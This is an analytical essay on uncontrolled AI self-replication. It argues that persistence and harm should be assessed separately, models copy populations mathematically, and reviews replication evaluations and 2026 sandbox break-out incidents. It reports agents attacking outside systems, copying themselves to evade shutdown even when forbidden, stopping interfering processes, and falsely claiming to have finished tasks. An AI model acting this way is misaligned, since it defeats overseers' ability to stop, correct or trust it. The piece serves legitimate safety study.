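# Persistence and harm in assessing uncontrolled AI replication

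## What uncontrolled replication, persistence and harm mean

Uncontrolled AI replication means an AI system making working copies of itself that no person or organisation directs or can reliably stop. Safety researchers have tested for this ability since 2023, and much of the debate has been about whether a given system could do it. How bad it would be also depends on how long the copies would keep running and how much damage they would do.

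In ordinary software, persistence and harm do not always occur together. Two worms (programs that spread from machine to machine without human action) show this, though neither involved AI. Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and was still running on many of them more than ten years later, though its operators had hardly ever used it. NotPetya spread through company networks within hours in June 2017, wiped the machines it reached and cost its victims more than $10 billion, by a White House estimate.

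### Weights, agents and the hardware a copy needs

A trained AI model is physically a large file of learned numbers, called its weights. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a news report on a laboratory study of self-copying, explains that the weights determine how the model processes information. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret. Their customers send text to the company's computers and get text back, without ever holding the file. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

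A model's weights do nothing until a computer loads and runs them. Five hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up a terabyte, several times the memory of a typical AI chip, so a single working copy of a model that size needs a server with several such chips. Smaller models can run on a laptop but are less capable. Either way, someone owns the hardware, pays for the electricity and can shut it off. A replicating AI system can therefore multiply only as fast as it gains access to suitable machines. The Conficker worm could spread much more easily because it was small enough to run unnoticed on an office PC.

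On its own, a model only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so it can act over many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop, in which a supporting program, called the scaffolding or harness, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action. The scaffolding carries it out on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. Newer set-ups are more permanent. *Agents of Chaos* presents case studies in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break such systems. Each agent was a long-running service with an owner, a dedicated machine, lasting storage and its own email account.

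An agent is usually spread across two or three places. The weights run on the developer's servers, the loop that calls the model runs on another machine, and the commands often take effect on a third. Kinniment and colleagues set up their tests this way, running the scaffolding outside the virtual machine where the agents did their work.

### Where the idea of autonomous replication came from

The same 2023 report gave the field its usual term for the ability to replicate: autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Its authors worked mostly in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit; the team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

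- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and take up another.

The list deliberately leaves out escape from the developer's control. Someone might steal or leak the weights, and replication would then start from a copy already outside that control. A test that required the model to escape first would miss this case. It would also miss the more common case of open-weight models, whose developers have made the weights public themselves.

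Kinniment and colleagues wanted to limit risk. While a system cannot keep itself going, its developer decides how long it runs and in how many instances, and can set some upper limit on what it might do. They argued that this limit becomes much harder to set once a system passes the ARA threshold, because one has to consider what it might accomplish with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies might buy more computers and train better successors. They might get better at something catastrophic, such as designing bioweapons, or simply run ransomware and blackmail on a huge scale.

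To test how close the models of 2023 were to ARA, the team gave twelve tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude. The team judged these tasks easier than ARA, so an agent that fails them is some way from ARA, but passing them all would not show that an agent is capable of it. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team called them "far from capable of ARA" but added that the result gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

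ARA is closer to a measure of persistence than of danger, because none of the four abilities measures damage. A system could have all four and spend years doing freelance work to pay its server bills. Great harm could also come within an afternoon from a system that has none of them and runs on computers its developer already pays for. In the 2023 account, a system first copies itself, and harm follows as the copies persist and multiply. This describes slow, accumulating harm well enough, but not an attack like NotPetya.

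### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outside organisations, and news reports began to say that the AI had escaped. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, thought that such loose phrases led people to misunderstand each other, and distinguished several events that the headlines conflated.

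Breaking in means gaining access to a computer system without permission, as any hacker does. Breaking out means leaving the environment in which a developer or tester has confined the agent. This environment, often called a sandbox, is meant to insulate the test from the wider internet, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* explains. Full escape means that a copy is running where its developer cannot reach it. Sourbut adds a fourth type, insider infiltration. By Sourbut's account, as of October 2026, breaking in and breaking out had both happened, while full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

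One of these can happen without the others. The best-known case combined two, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the attack, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers more than 17,000 recorded events from it. Most of the other cases were only break-ins. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that, of the cases known by early August 2026, only the Hugging Face attack involved breaking out. In other cases, Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given OpenAI's and Anthropic's models internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute had turned on internet access deliberately, and Scientific American also reported that the agents there never left their sandboxes.

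Much of the coverage still did not distinguish between these events. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all escaped their test environments, which does not match Transformer's account of the Anthropic cases. Willison (2026) quotes a headline that calls a Google case a "breakout", which does not tell readers how the model came to be online. Fortune (2026) suspected that metaphors such as models that "escape" like prisoners were making things worse.

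The bigger jump is from breaking out to full escape. A short notice about a newsletter, the University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), goes straight from agents leaving a sandbox to agents that might survive on various internet hosts. This skips the hard part, because an agent that leaves its sandbox can act in new places, but its weights normally stay on the developer's servers. Each further step it takes is a request to those servers, so the developer can cut it off, though noticing the breakout may take a while. Security specialists call the time between an intrusion and its discovery the dwell time. In the cases that Transformer reviewed, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months.

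How an incident is labelled affects what people fix. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute and warned that conflating them would lead to the wrong remedy. If a tester left the internet connected by accident, the remedy is a better check on settings, and rebuilding the sandbox would achieve little. A copy on a stranger's server would be a different problem, since somebody would first have to find the server. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the same year's headlines into four groups by cause and places the weak point in ordinary infrastructure in three of them.

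### Copying the weights or copying the instructions

In a middle case, the agent copies itself to another machine without copying the model's weights. Agents that use the same model often differ only in a few text files, which contain their instructions, notes on past work and to-do lists. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, these files total around 50 kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is twenty million times larger. If a second machine runs an agent from copies of these files and calls the same company's hosted model, there are two working copies of the agent, although nobody has copied the model. Some writers call such a system a "personality self-replicator". A plainer name for the process is "instruction-copying", as opposed to "weight-copying", in which the model file itself is copied to the new machine.

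Instruction-copying needs little hardware, because the model runs on another company's machines. But someone has to pay for the calls, and the company that hosts the model can close the account. A weight-copying system doesn't depend on such a company, but each copy needs hardware that can hold the model, and if the developer keeps the weights secret, the system first has to get the file past the developer's security. An agent that runs on an open-weight model needs neither a stolen file nor an account with a model provider, which leaves only the owner of the hardware to switch it off.

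People who have compared the two tend to expect instruction-copying to arrive sooner than weight-copying and to do less harm, with scams, spam and wasted computing like those caused by computer viruses. Part of their reasoning is that a model capable of copying out its own weights could also do far worse things. That seems right for closed models. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because downloading the weights takes no special skill and so is no evidence of how dangerous the model is.

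The definition of uncontrolled replication doesn't depend on how the copying began. A system might start it unprompted or drift into it from a careless instruction, or a human might launch it on purpose. Kinniment and colleagues had both deliberate misuse and alignment failures in mind. Conficker, for example, was written and released by people, and it kept running long after they had stopped using it. A fleet of agents that a criminal still directs is closer to a botnet, a set of compromised machines under common direction. Replication becomes uncontrolled once that person loses control of the copies, or if they never meant to keep it. Victims may not notice the difference, but the police would, because a botnet has an operator to arrest.

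### Persistence, one-off harm and ongoing harm

Persistence is how long a system, or a population of its copies, keeps running despite failures and attempts to remove it. One of the twelve tasks from 2023 tested persistence on the smallest scale by requiring a script that would restart the agent's scaffolding within five minutes of a crash. While testing its script, the Claude-based agent issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffolding had been on that machine.

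Whether a population of copies grows or shrinks depends on its copying rate, the share of running copies that produce a new copy per day, and its removal rate, the share that go down or are shut down per day. With copying rate *c* and removal rate *r*, *N* copies today become about *N* × (1 + *c* − *r*) tomorrow. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a thousand copies, with a copying rate of 5% and a removal rate of 10%. The average copy lasts ten days, while the population halves about every two weeks and falls to one copy after about four and a half months. If the copying rate were also 10%, each copy would still last ten days on average, but the population would on average not shrink. How quickly defenders can shut down one copy is therefore a poor guide to how long the population will last. Real rates would also change as defenders learned and easy targets ran out.

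Defenders rarely observe these rates directly. For worms, they estimate the number of infected machines using a sinkhole, a server they control that receives traffic from those machines.

Harm can be one-off or ongoing. One-off harm is damage from a single act, whether or not the system survives afterwards. NotPetya did one-off harm, even though its victims spent weeks rebuilding their networks, because deleting every copy of the program the next morning would have saved them very little. Ongoing harm is damage that accumulates while copies keep running, such as the money taken by a scam or the cost of stolen computing time. It is roughly the damage one copy does in a day multiplied by the total number of copy-days, which is the sum of the days each copy runs. The thousand copies in the shrinking example would run for about 20,000 copy-days, so at an invented $10 a day each, they would do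 $200,000 of damage. Doubling the removal rate to 20% would reduce that to about $67,000, but it would not reduce the damage from an act that was over on the first day.

The distinction between one-off and ongoing harm also applies to threat models, which set out who or what causes harm, how, and what must be true for it to happen. A threat model based on one-off harm needs an explanation of how a system could do so much damage in a single act, but it does not have to involve copies. If the harm is ongoing, the threat model needs a reason why the copies would keep running.

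## The argument for assessing persistence and harm separately

Assessments of self-replicating AI often group persistence and harm together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai, has a single category for self-replication that covers uncontrolled spread, persistence across clusters of computers, heavy use of resources and disruption of other services. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares threat models from METR, OpenAI and DeepMind and finds that all of them include self-replication as an ability that could give an AI system "a dangerous level of agency". A high score in such a broad category could mean either replication that lasts for years but does little harm or replication that ends within a day but does severe harm.

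The case for making two assessments instead of one rests on three premises:

1. Persistence and harm depend on different abilities.
2. Evaluators need different tests to measure them.
3. Defenders need different measures to reduce them.

If these hold, a single score for "replication risk" misleads. A system that scores 9 out of 10 for persistence and 1 for harm has the same average as one that scores 1 for persistence and 9 for harm. But defenders might spend years finding and shutting down copies of the first, while they would have to protect the second's likely targets before it ever ran.

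To persist, a system must get hold of computers, keep its copies running on them and recover when something breaks, which is roughly what the ARA tests of 2023 measured. To do great harm in one act, it needs access to something valuable or dangerous and the skill to wreck or misuse it. The two sets of abilities overlap, since an agent that can break into computers could run copies on them or wipe them. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models populations that grow faster the better their members are at hacking. Scores for persistence and harm will therefore probably rise together from one generation of models to the next, but a given system can still score high on one and low on the other. An agent that writes advertisements for a small fee, for example, might pay its server bill for years without being able to break into anything.

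*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that spread by copying their instruction files, considers how hard it would be to prevent such copying, how hard it would be to shut the copies down, and how much harm they would do if left running. It proposes narrower tests, such as whether an agent can keep itself running on a hosting service for, say, a week, and whether it can make further copies and how often it would choose to. An agent could pass both tests without the evaluators learning anything about how much damage the copies might do. They would need another kind of test to assess that, such as an exercise on a practice network.

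The defences in the essay depend mainly on hosting companies, model providers and payment firms, each of which could limit ongoing harm by cutting off something that a copy depends on. Likely victims need backups to limit one-off harm, along with systems that one intruder cannot take down all at once. A few measures help with both kinds of harm. For example, a developer that stops thieves from taking its model weights prevents long-lived copies and any harm they might have done on their first day.

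### Apollo Research's scale of severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have already rated imagined AI disasters on two axes. They wanted to make the term "loss of control" usable for policymakers, because official documents define it differently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover an agent that cheats on a test. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues thought it implausible that any AI system on the market would meet it.

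In their scheme, severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event's "harm trajectory", which includes stopping the AI system from doing further harm and stopping any harmful process it has already set off. They compare the trajectory to a row of falling dominoes. Interrupting it means stopping the row partway, and does not include standing the fallen dominoes up again.

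The team reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a given outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. They based six of these figures on existing estimates for similar disasters and the other six on their own rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involves war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

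From the resulting chart they derived three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a whole database after its user had told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
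- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. The threshold comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least that much in losses. None of the 12 scenarios falls below the line, as eight count as bounded and the four extinction scenarios count as strict. The team took this as a sign that researchers do not mean minor mishaps when they write about loss of control.

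Stix and colleagues do not treat the scheme's boundaries as exact or estimate how likely any scenario is, and they suspect that extinction makes up so much of the chart partly because its cost is easy to calculate. They also call money an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted to measure. It is a very rough one for persistence. The scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate how hard an event would be to interrupt, so the team used the same dollar figure for both axes, reasoning that events that take longer to stop usually cost more. Each scenario therefore has the same score for persistence as for severity, and all 12 lie on a diagonal. Because the method guarantees this result, the chart cannot show whether severe events also tend to be persistent. By the team's formula, NotPetya, at $10 billion, would score about 68 out of 100 for both severity and persistence, although it spread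 through its victims' networks within hours.

Even with better data, the persistence axis would not measure how long an AI system survives. If an AI system helped start a pandemic and its developer deleted it the same day, the event would be very persistent in Apollo's sense, because the disease would keep spreading, but the system would not have lasted. By contrast, a thousand idle copies could run for ten years and cause hardly any harm to interrupt. The distinction also affects which safeguards people choose. Stix and colleagues recommend care over where an AI system is deployed, what it can access and what it is permitted to do. These limits reduce what a single act can destroy, however long the system runs afterwards.

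### How copying and removal determine the total damage

The copying and removal rates give a measure of survival itself. Let *N*₀ be the number of copies at the start, *g* the copying rate and *r* the removal rate, both per day. If copying and removal go on continuously, the number of copies after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^((*g* − *r*)*t*)

Crawley and Tanaka use an equation of the same form for agents that work independently. Their version of the copying rate is the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, times the number of agents a success adds, divided by the time an attempt takes. They also count agents that the population recruits, which need not be exact copies.

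The total harm is

total harm = one-off harm + *h* × copy-days

where *h* is the ongoing harm that one copy does in a day. If *r* is larger than *g*, the population dies out and its copy-days add up to *N*₀/(*r* − *g*). To see why, it helps to count copies. A copy lasts 1/*r* days on average and makes *g*/*r* new copies in that time. When *g*/*r* is below one, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the number of copies that ever run comes to *N*₀/(1 − *g*/*r*). Multiplying this by the average life of 1/*r* days gives *N*₀/(*r* − *g*).

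The figures below are invented. They are based on 100 initial copies, a copying rate of 0.10 per day and ongoing harm of $10 per copy per day.

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies that ever run | Copy-days | Ongoing harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 5 days | 200 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 days | 300 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 days | 600 | 5,000 | $50,000 |
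| 0.11 | 9.1 days | 1,100 | 10,000 | $100,000 |

When the removal rate falls from 0.15 to 0.11, the average copy lasts about a third longer, but copy-days increase fivefold because the gap between the removal and copying rates shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01. A small improvement in defence can therefore prevent a lot of ongoing harm when the two rates are close. If *h* is zero, there is no ongoing harm in any row of the table. If one copy does $5 million of damage on the first day, the total is $5.1 million at a removal rate of 0.11 and $5.02 million at 0.15, so the faster removal saves less than 2%.

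The same arithmetic can be used to calculate the removal rate defenders need to exceed for a given doubling time. Suppose a population doubles every three days when nobody removes any copies. Its copying rate is then ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 per day. The population shrinks only if the removal rate is higher than that, which means copies must last less than about 4.3 days on average. A doubling time from a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence about persistence unless it is compared with how long copies survive outside the laboratory.

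If removal is slower than copying, copy-days grow without limit under the formula. With the invented copying rate of 0.10 and a removal rate of 0.08, the original 100 copies would become about 148,000 within a year. The rates would probably change long before then, as suitable machines became scarce or defenders started to take the problem seriously. The model is therefore much more useful for comparing cases over weeks or months than for predicting the eventual size of a growing population.

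The copying rate might also depend on how many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that pool their discoveries, so that a larger group is more likely to obtain new machines. A small population can then shrink while a large population of identical agents grows. In their illustration, a group of 16 agents declines, but a group of more than about 463 grows. They do not offer these numbers as predictions, and they leave out the possibility that defenders would notice a larger group sooner. Still, their model gives a reason not to rely on tests of a few agents. By their account, OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, and has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

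### Whether a lasting population would become dangerous

So far *h* has been a fixed number. Segerie (2024), then at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that it would not stay fixed. Segerie considers an open-weight or leaked model that can earn enough to pay for its computing and adapt well enough to avoid shutdown. People would already have downloaded the weights, so nobody could recall them. Shutting down the internet would stop the supply of food to cities. Removing every copy would cost too much, and a single surviving copy could start the spread again. Segerie thinks the number of copies would probably level off, leaving something like an endemic virus.

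Copies that are better at surviving leave more copies behind, so selection makes the population more capable and better at preserving itself over time. Segerie expected this pressure to push it "toward a full takeover eventually", and gave a 60% probability that ARA with full adaptation would set off an irreversible and gradual loss of control. On this view, a population that people cannot remove is already close to a point of no return, even if it has done little damage so far. Segerie thought the earliest systems would probably be "very dumb" and that people could perhaps stop them if they became too disruptive. The post, published in May 2024, put the arrival of the threat anywhere from six months to five years away. Sourbut still counted full escape as hypothetical in October 2026.

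Several people who replied to the post thought ARA was a poor threat model. They argued that self-replicating systems would have to operate on the fringes of society and withstand constant attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, the systems would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. The respondents saw a more serious danger in those companies and their customers meanwhile giving millions of other AI systems access to sensitive work. One respondent added that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than the dangers it roughly correlated with, and that people had since mistaken it for a danger itself.

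The critics also called ARA a low bar, since most people could learn to rent a server, whereas the more plausible disasters involve expert or superhuman hacking. One reply disagreed about how low the bar was, putting it at the level of a decent software engineer. A low bar can still be useful, because a system that cannot keep itself running on rented computers is unlikely to do something much harder on its own. Failing an ARA test is therefore fairly reassuring about what the system could do as an independent agent. It is less reassuring about what the system could do with access its developer has given it, as one of the test's defenders conceded. Passing the test provides very little evidence about harm either way.

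One reply came close to arguing for two separate assessments. Its author argued that AI systems of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. But the author expressly did not claim that such systems could cause significant damage or pose a takeover risk, which would probably require further abilities or many more resources.

Persistence might also matter indirectly. If governments wanted AI companies to slow down, a surviving AI population that kept improving could make the slowdown harder to sustain, because the companies would fear falling behind it. One respondent guessed that powerful uncontrolled AI systems might make a serious effort to slow down 20% less likely to work. The critics answered that a world able to halt its largest AI companies could also restrict the much smaller supply of computing power that the copies would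 depend on. That is plausible if most of the copies need data-centre hardware, but less plausible if they run on ordinary computers.

A later essay in the same debate, written after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, argues that replicating agents are probably not an existential threat, because they would face defenders with better models and much more computing power, and the owners of expensive hardware would want to take it back. The essay forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the computing power used for running AI models. It makes exceptions for cases where AI companies neglect their own security or cannot deploy their best models for defence. It also suggests that an early outbreak could be useful as a warning.

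This argument concerns human extinction and takeover, and it does not rule out a great deal of lesser harm. A reader who works in computer security replied that, in their experience, at least two in three companies could not hold out for more than a few weeks against a moderately skilled attacker. The reader had already lowered this estimate to correct for bias, since clients often call during or just after an attack. If the estimate is even roughly right, a short-lived population of mediocre agents could cause serious damage without posing any threat of takeover.

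The disagreement is largely about how fast a surviving population would adapt, and nobody in these exchanges had data on that. The model can still show when adaptation would matter. Suppose *h* starts at $10 per copy-day and grows by 0.5% a day as the copies adapt. At a removal rate of 0.15, the invented population above would do about $22,000 of ongoing harm instead of $20,000. At 0.11, the figure would double from $100,000 to $200,000. If *h* grew by 1% a day, the total at 0.11 would have no limit, because the damage per copy would rise as fast as the number of copies fell. So adaptation does link harm to persistence, but the link is strong only where the population is growing, stable or shrinking very slowly. If *h* starts at zero, a percentage increase leaves it at zero. The copies would have to start doing some new kind of damage, and anyone arguing that adaptation leads to harm would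 have to explain why they would.

### What selection would favour

Selection might supply that reason. In biology, it has produced many organisms that cause harm without intending to. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in open environments without anyone choosing. They are concerned about the move from the first to the second. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics do for resistant bacteria. Harm does not require great intelligence either, since the rabies virus manipulates animals far more complex than itself. The researchers also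 expect that any efficient self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry cites different precedents from biology, noting that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. Boudry also doubts that today's AI systems are anywhere near a Darwinian struggle. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* presents the view, developed by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, that AI systems are more like domesticated animals because people decide which ones to develop further and can select for obedience. Both philosophers still accept that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

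Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, so a move to the ecosystem scenario is possible even though evolution has played no part yet. They also argue that, when some experts fear the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This second argument supports caution but does not show that selection would make replicating systems more harmful.

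In the model, selection acts on the difference between *g* and *r*. It favours anything that helps copies multiply or avoid removal, and changes *h* only as a side effect. Taking more computing power from other people would help copies multiply, so selection could well increase that kind of ongoing harm. Conspicuous damage would often make copies less likely to persist, because it gives defenders a reason to act. Some of Segerie's respondents also said that people might tolerate autonomous systems that did not interfere with others, in which case the least harmful populations could be among the most persistent. A single catastrophic attack would not help the attacker's copies multiply unless it also disabled the people removing them. Selection therefore gives some reason to expect persistent populations to cause ongoing harm, but much less reason to expect them to cause one-off catastrophes.

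Evolution also needs variation. Exact copies of a model's weights do not vary, but agents that write to their own instruction files change, and their copies inherit the changes. *Personality Self-Replicators* therefore predicts that evolution will take hold more easily among agents that copy instructions. Slower removal also gives variation many more chances to arise, because more new copies are made. In the invented example, there would be 200 new copies at a removal rate of 0.15 and 1,000 at a rate of 0.11.

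Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess this possibility directly. They would ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable a model is. Their assessment would cover five properties of the agent and its surroundings: whether the agent can create new instances by itself, whether prompts, memories or tools pass from one instance to the next, whether these can change, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and what the agent can reach, such as cloud servers. This would help regulators judge whether a population could last and change, but none of the five properties measures damage, so regulators would still need to assess harm separately.

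### Whether the need for computing power links them

The cost of computing power might also tie harm to persistence. According to Segerie, if a suitable chip costs $1 an hour, a copy has to bring in $1 an hour without interruption to survive. At $24 a day, the 2,000 copy-days in the earlier example would cost $48,000 in computing, and the 10,000 copy-days would cost $240,000.

Who loses depends on how the copies get their computing power. If they pay for it with money earned by honest work, their customers get something in return, and *h* could be close to zero. If they steal the money or run on other people's machines without permission, the victims lose at least roughly the cost of the computing, and persistence and ongoing harm become hard to separate. The laboratory worm that CleverHans describes is an example, because it takes its computing power from the machines it compromises.

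*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, doubts that a lone AI system could cover its costs through legal or illegal work. Any firm that wants an AI worker could start one for less than the lone system needs to earn to keep running, and organised criminals would have the same advantage in illegal work. If that is right, many copies would run out of money before defenders got to them. The argument is weaker for systems that run on stolen computing power, since they do not have to match anyone's prices. The surviving copies might then be mostly ones that steal, so a persistent population would almost by definition do some ongoing harm. However, a system that could not pay its costs for long might still carry out a one-off attack, which needs computing power only until it is finished.

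## What laboratory tests of AI self-replication have measured

Since March 2025, several teams have tested under controlled conditions whether an AI system can copy itself at all. They have mostly measured one part of the copying rate, the chance that an attempt succeeds, usually after removing some of the hard steps. A few teams also timed the attempts. The teams have paid much less attention to persistence, and damage appears only as a side effect. Nobody has measured how fast AI systems would copy themselves outside a laboratory, or how long the copies would last there.

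### Copying to a machine within reach

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked each of 32 AI systems to make a separate, running copy of itself on another device. The copy had to include the model and the program that runs it as an agent, both of which had to respond to messages. It also had to be able to keep running without the original. The researchers gave no step-by-step instructions and did not help during the trials.

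Most of the models had open weights, so the study could test weight-copying, which is harder than instruction-copying.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest models among them had 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. These rates are rough because each system had only ten trials. The 10% result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, and the 70% result with about 40% to 89%.

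The result seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on parts of the replication process and judged the risk minimal. The Fudan team's successful models ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues suspected that scaffolding explained the difference, and complained that the companies had not published enough about theirs for anyone to check. The Fudan scaffolding made the model write down what it had learned and what was still missing, and plan three steps ahead. It probably also helped that the researchers had given each system access to the second device, so it did not have to find a machine or break into one.

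The team then tried three harder situations. In one, the system was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people meant to shut it down. In another, the target lacked software, disk space or a normal network connection. In the third, the researchers told the system to avoid being shut down. The system succeeded at least once in each situation, which shows that success is possible but not how often it happens. The shutdown test comes closest to measuring persistence, but the trials were short, with a two-hour limit even for models above 70 billion parameters.

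Some systems stopped other programs that interfered with the copying. On a shared server, this could have done real damage. The researchers recorded it as unexpected behaviour and did not try to estimate the potential harm.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a benchmark from April 2025, tests the parts of replication separately. Its 20 task families contain 65 individual tasks by one of the institute's counts and 86 by another. They cover four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and persistence. The main addition to the 2023 ARA list is theft of the weights, which Kinniment and colleagues had deliberately left out.

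The institute tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest version of each task. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts scores slightly above 50%. That success rate may be good enough for a system that can keep trying unobserved, but it is much less useful if the first failure alerts somebody.

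The models were good at renting computers through providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to get past realistic protection for model weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

This last weakness bears directly on persistence, which the institute defines as keeping access to new machines and staying out of human control "for extended periods". But its example of a persistence task is building a system to direct a network of machines, according to a fixed specification. An agent could pass this test without any copy surviving for a week. The institute also simulated outside services where it could, so no real bank or hosting company was looking for the agent.

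Some scores may be too low because models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. The institute claims that a model which cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but not that a model which passes them all can. It thought the harm from replication could range from a nuisance like a bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and *RepliBench* has no task that would show which to expect.

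The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), gives measured self-replication capability as 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The 60% is a score on the institute's evaluations, not the probability that a model would replicate on the open internet. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously over the same period.

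### A threat of termination

A test of persistence needs something that removes copies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory added this in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, its February 2026 risk report. In an earlier experiment, the laboratory had asked agents to keep a service running under heavy demand, without telling them to copy themselves. Larger models tended to copy themselves more than smaller ones from the same family, although some very capable models stayed within their limits. A threat of shutdown could make a model start copying itself even when the researchers had forbidden it.

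In the new experiment, an automatic process kept removing running instances of a service that the agent had been told to keep available. The agent could start replacements in the same place, where the process would remove them too, or set up the service separately, where the process could not reach it. Only setting it up separately counted as completing the task.

The laboratory tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 21 set-ups. In 18 of these, the agent started at least one new instance in some trials, but in only seven did it ever get the service out of reach of the process that was removing instances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had the highest success rate, at 70%. A small Mistral model started new instances in every trial but never escaped removal, so the ability to copy did not guarantee the ability to persist.

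The opposition was weak, however, because the process followed a fixed rule and did not search for the new location. An administrator who noticed the extra instances could have deleted them or shut down the whole cluster. The experiment shows whether an agent can avoid one predictable threat, but a security team would be much less predictable.

As a crude indicator of harm, it did record how often an agent started more than three instances. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 90% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest total for overuse but completed the task in only 20% of trials. On a shared cluster, such an agent would waste computing power and might crowd out other services while failing to save its own. The report does not quantify these effects. These models came out between 2024 and May 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

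### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

In the Fudan and Shanghai tests, the agents already had access to the machines they copied themselves to. In a May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the agent first had to break into a server, then install a model there and get it to answer requests. The team had planted one flaw in each server that was fairly easy to exploit, and left out the defences a real company would normally have. It also told the agent which server to attack, and made sure that server had chips powerful enough to run the model.

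Success rose steeply from one generation of models to the next. The table shows results for the first target.

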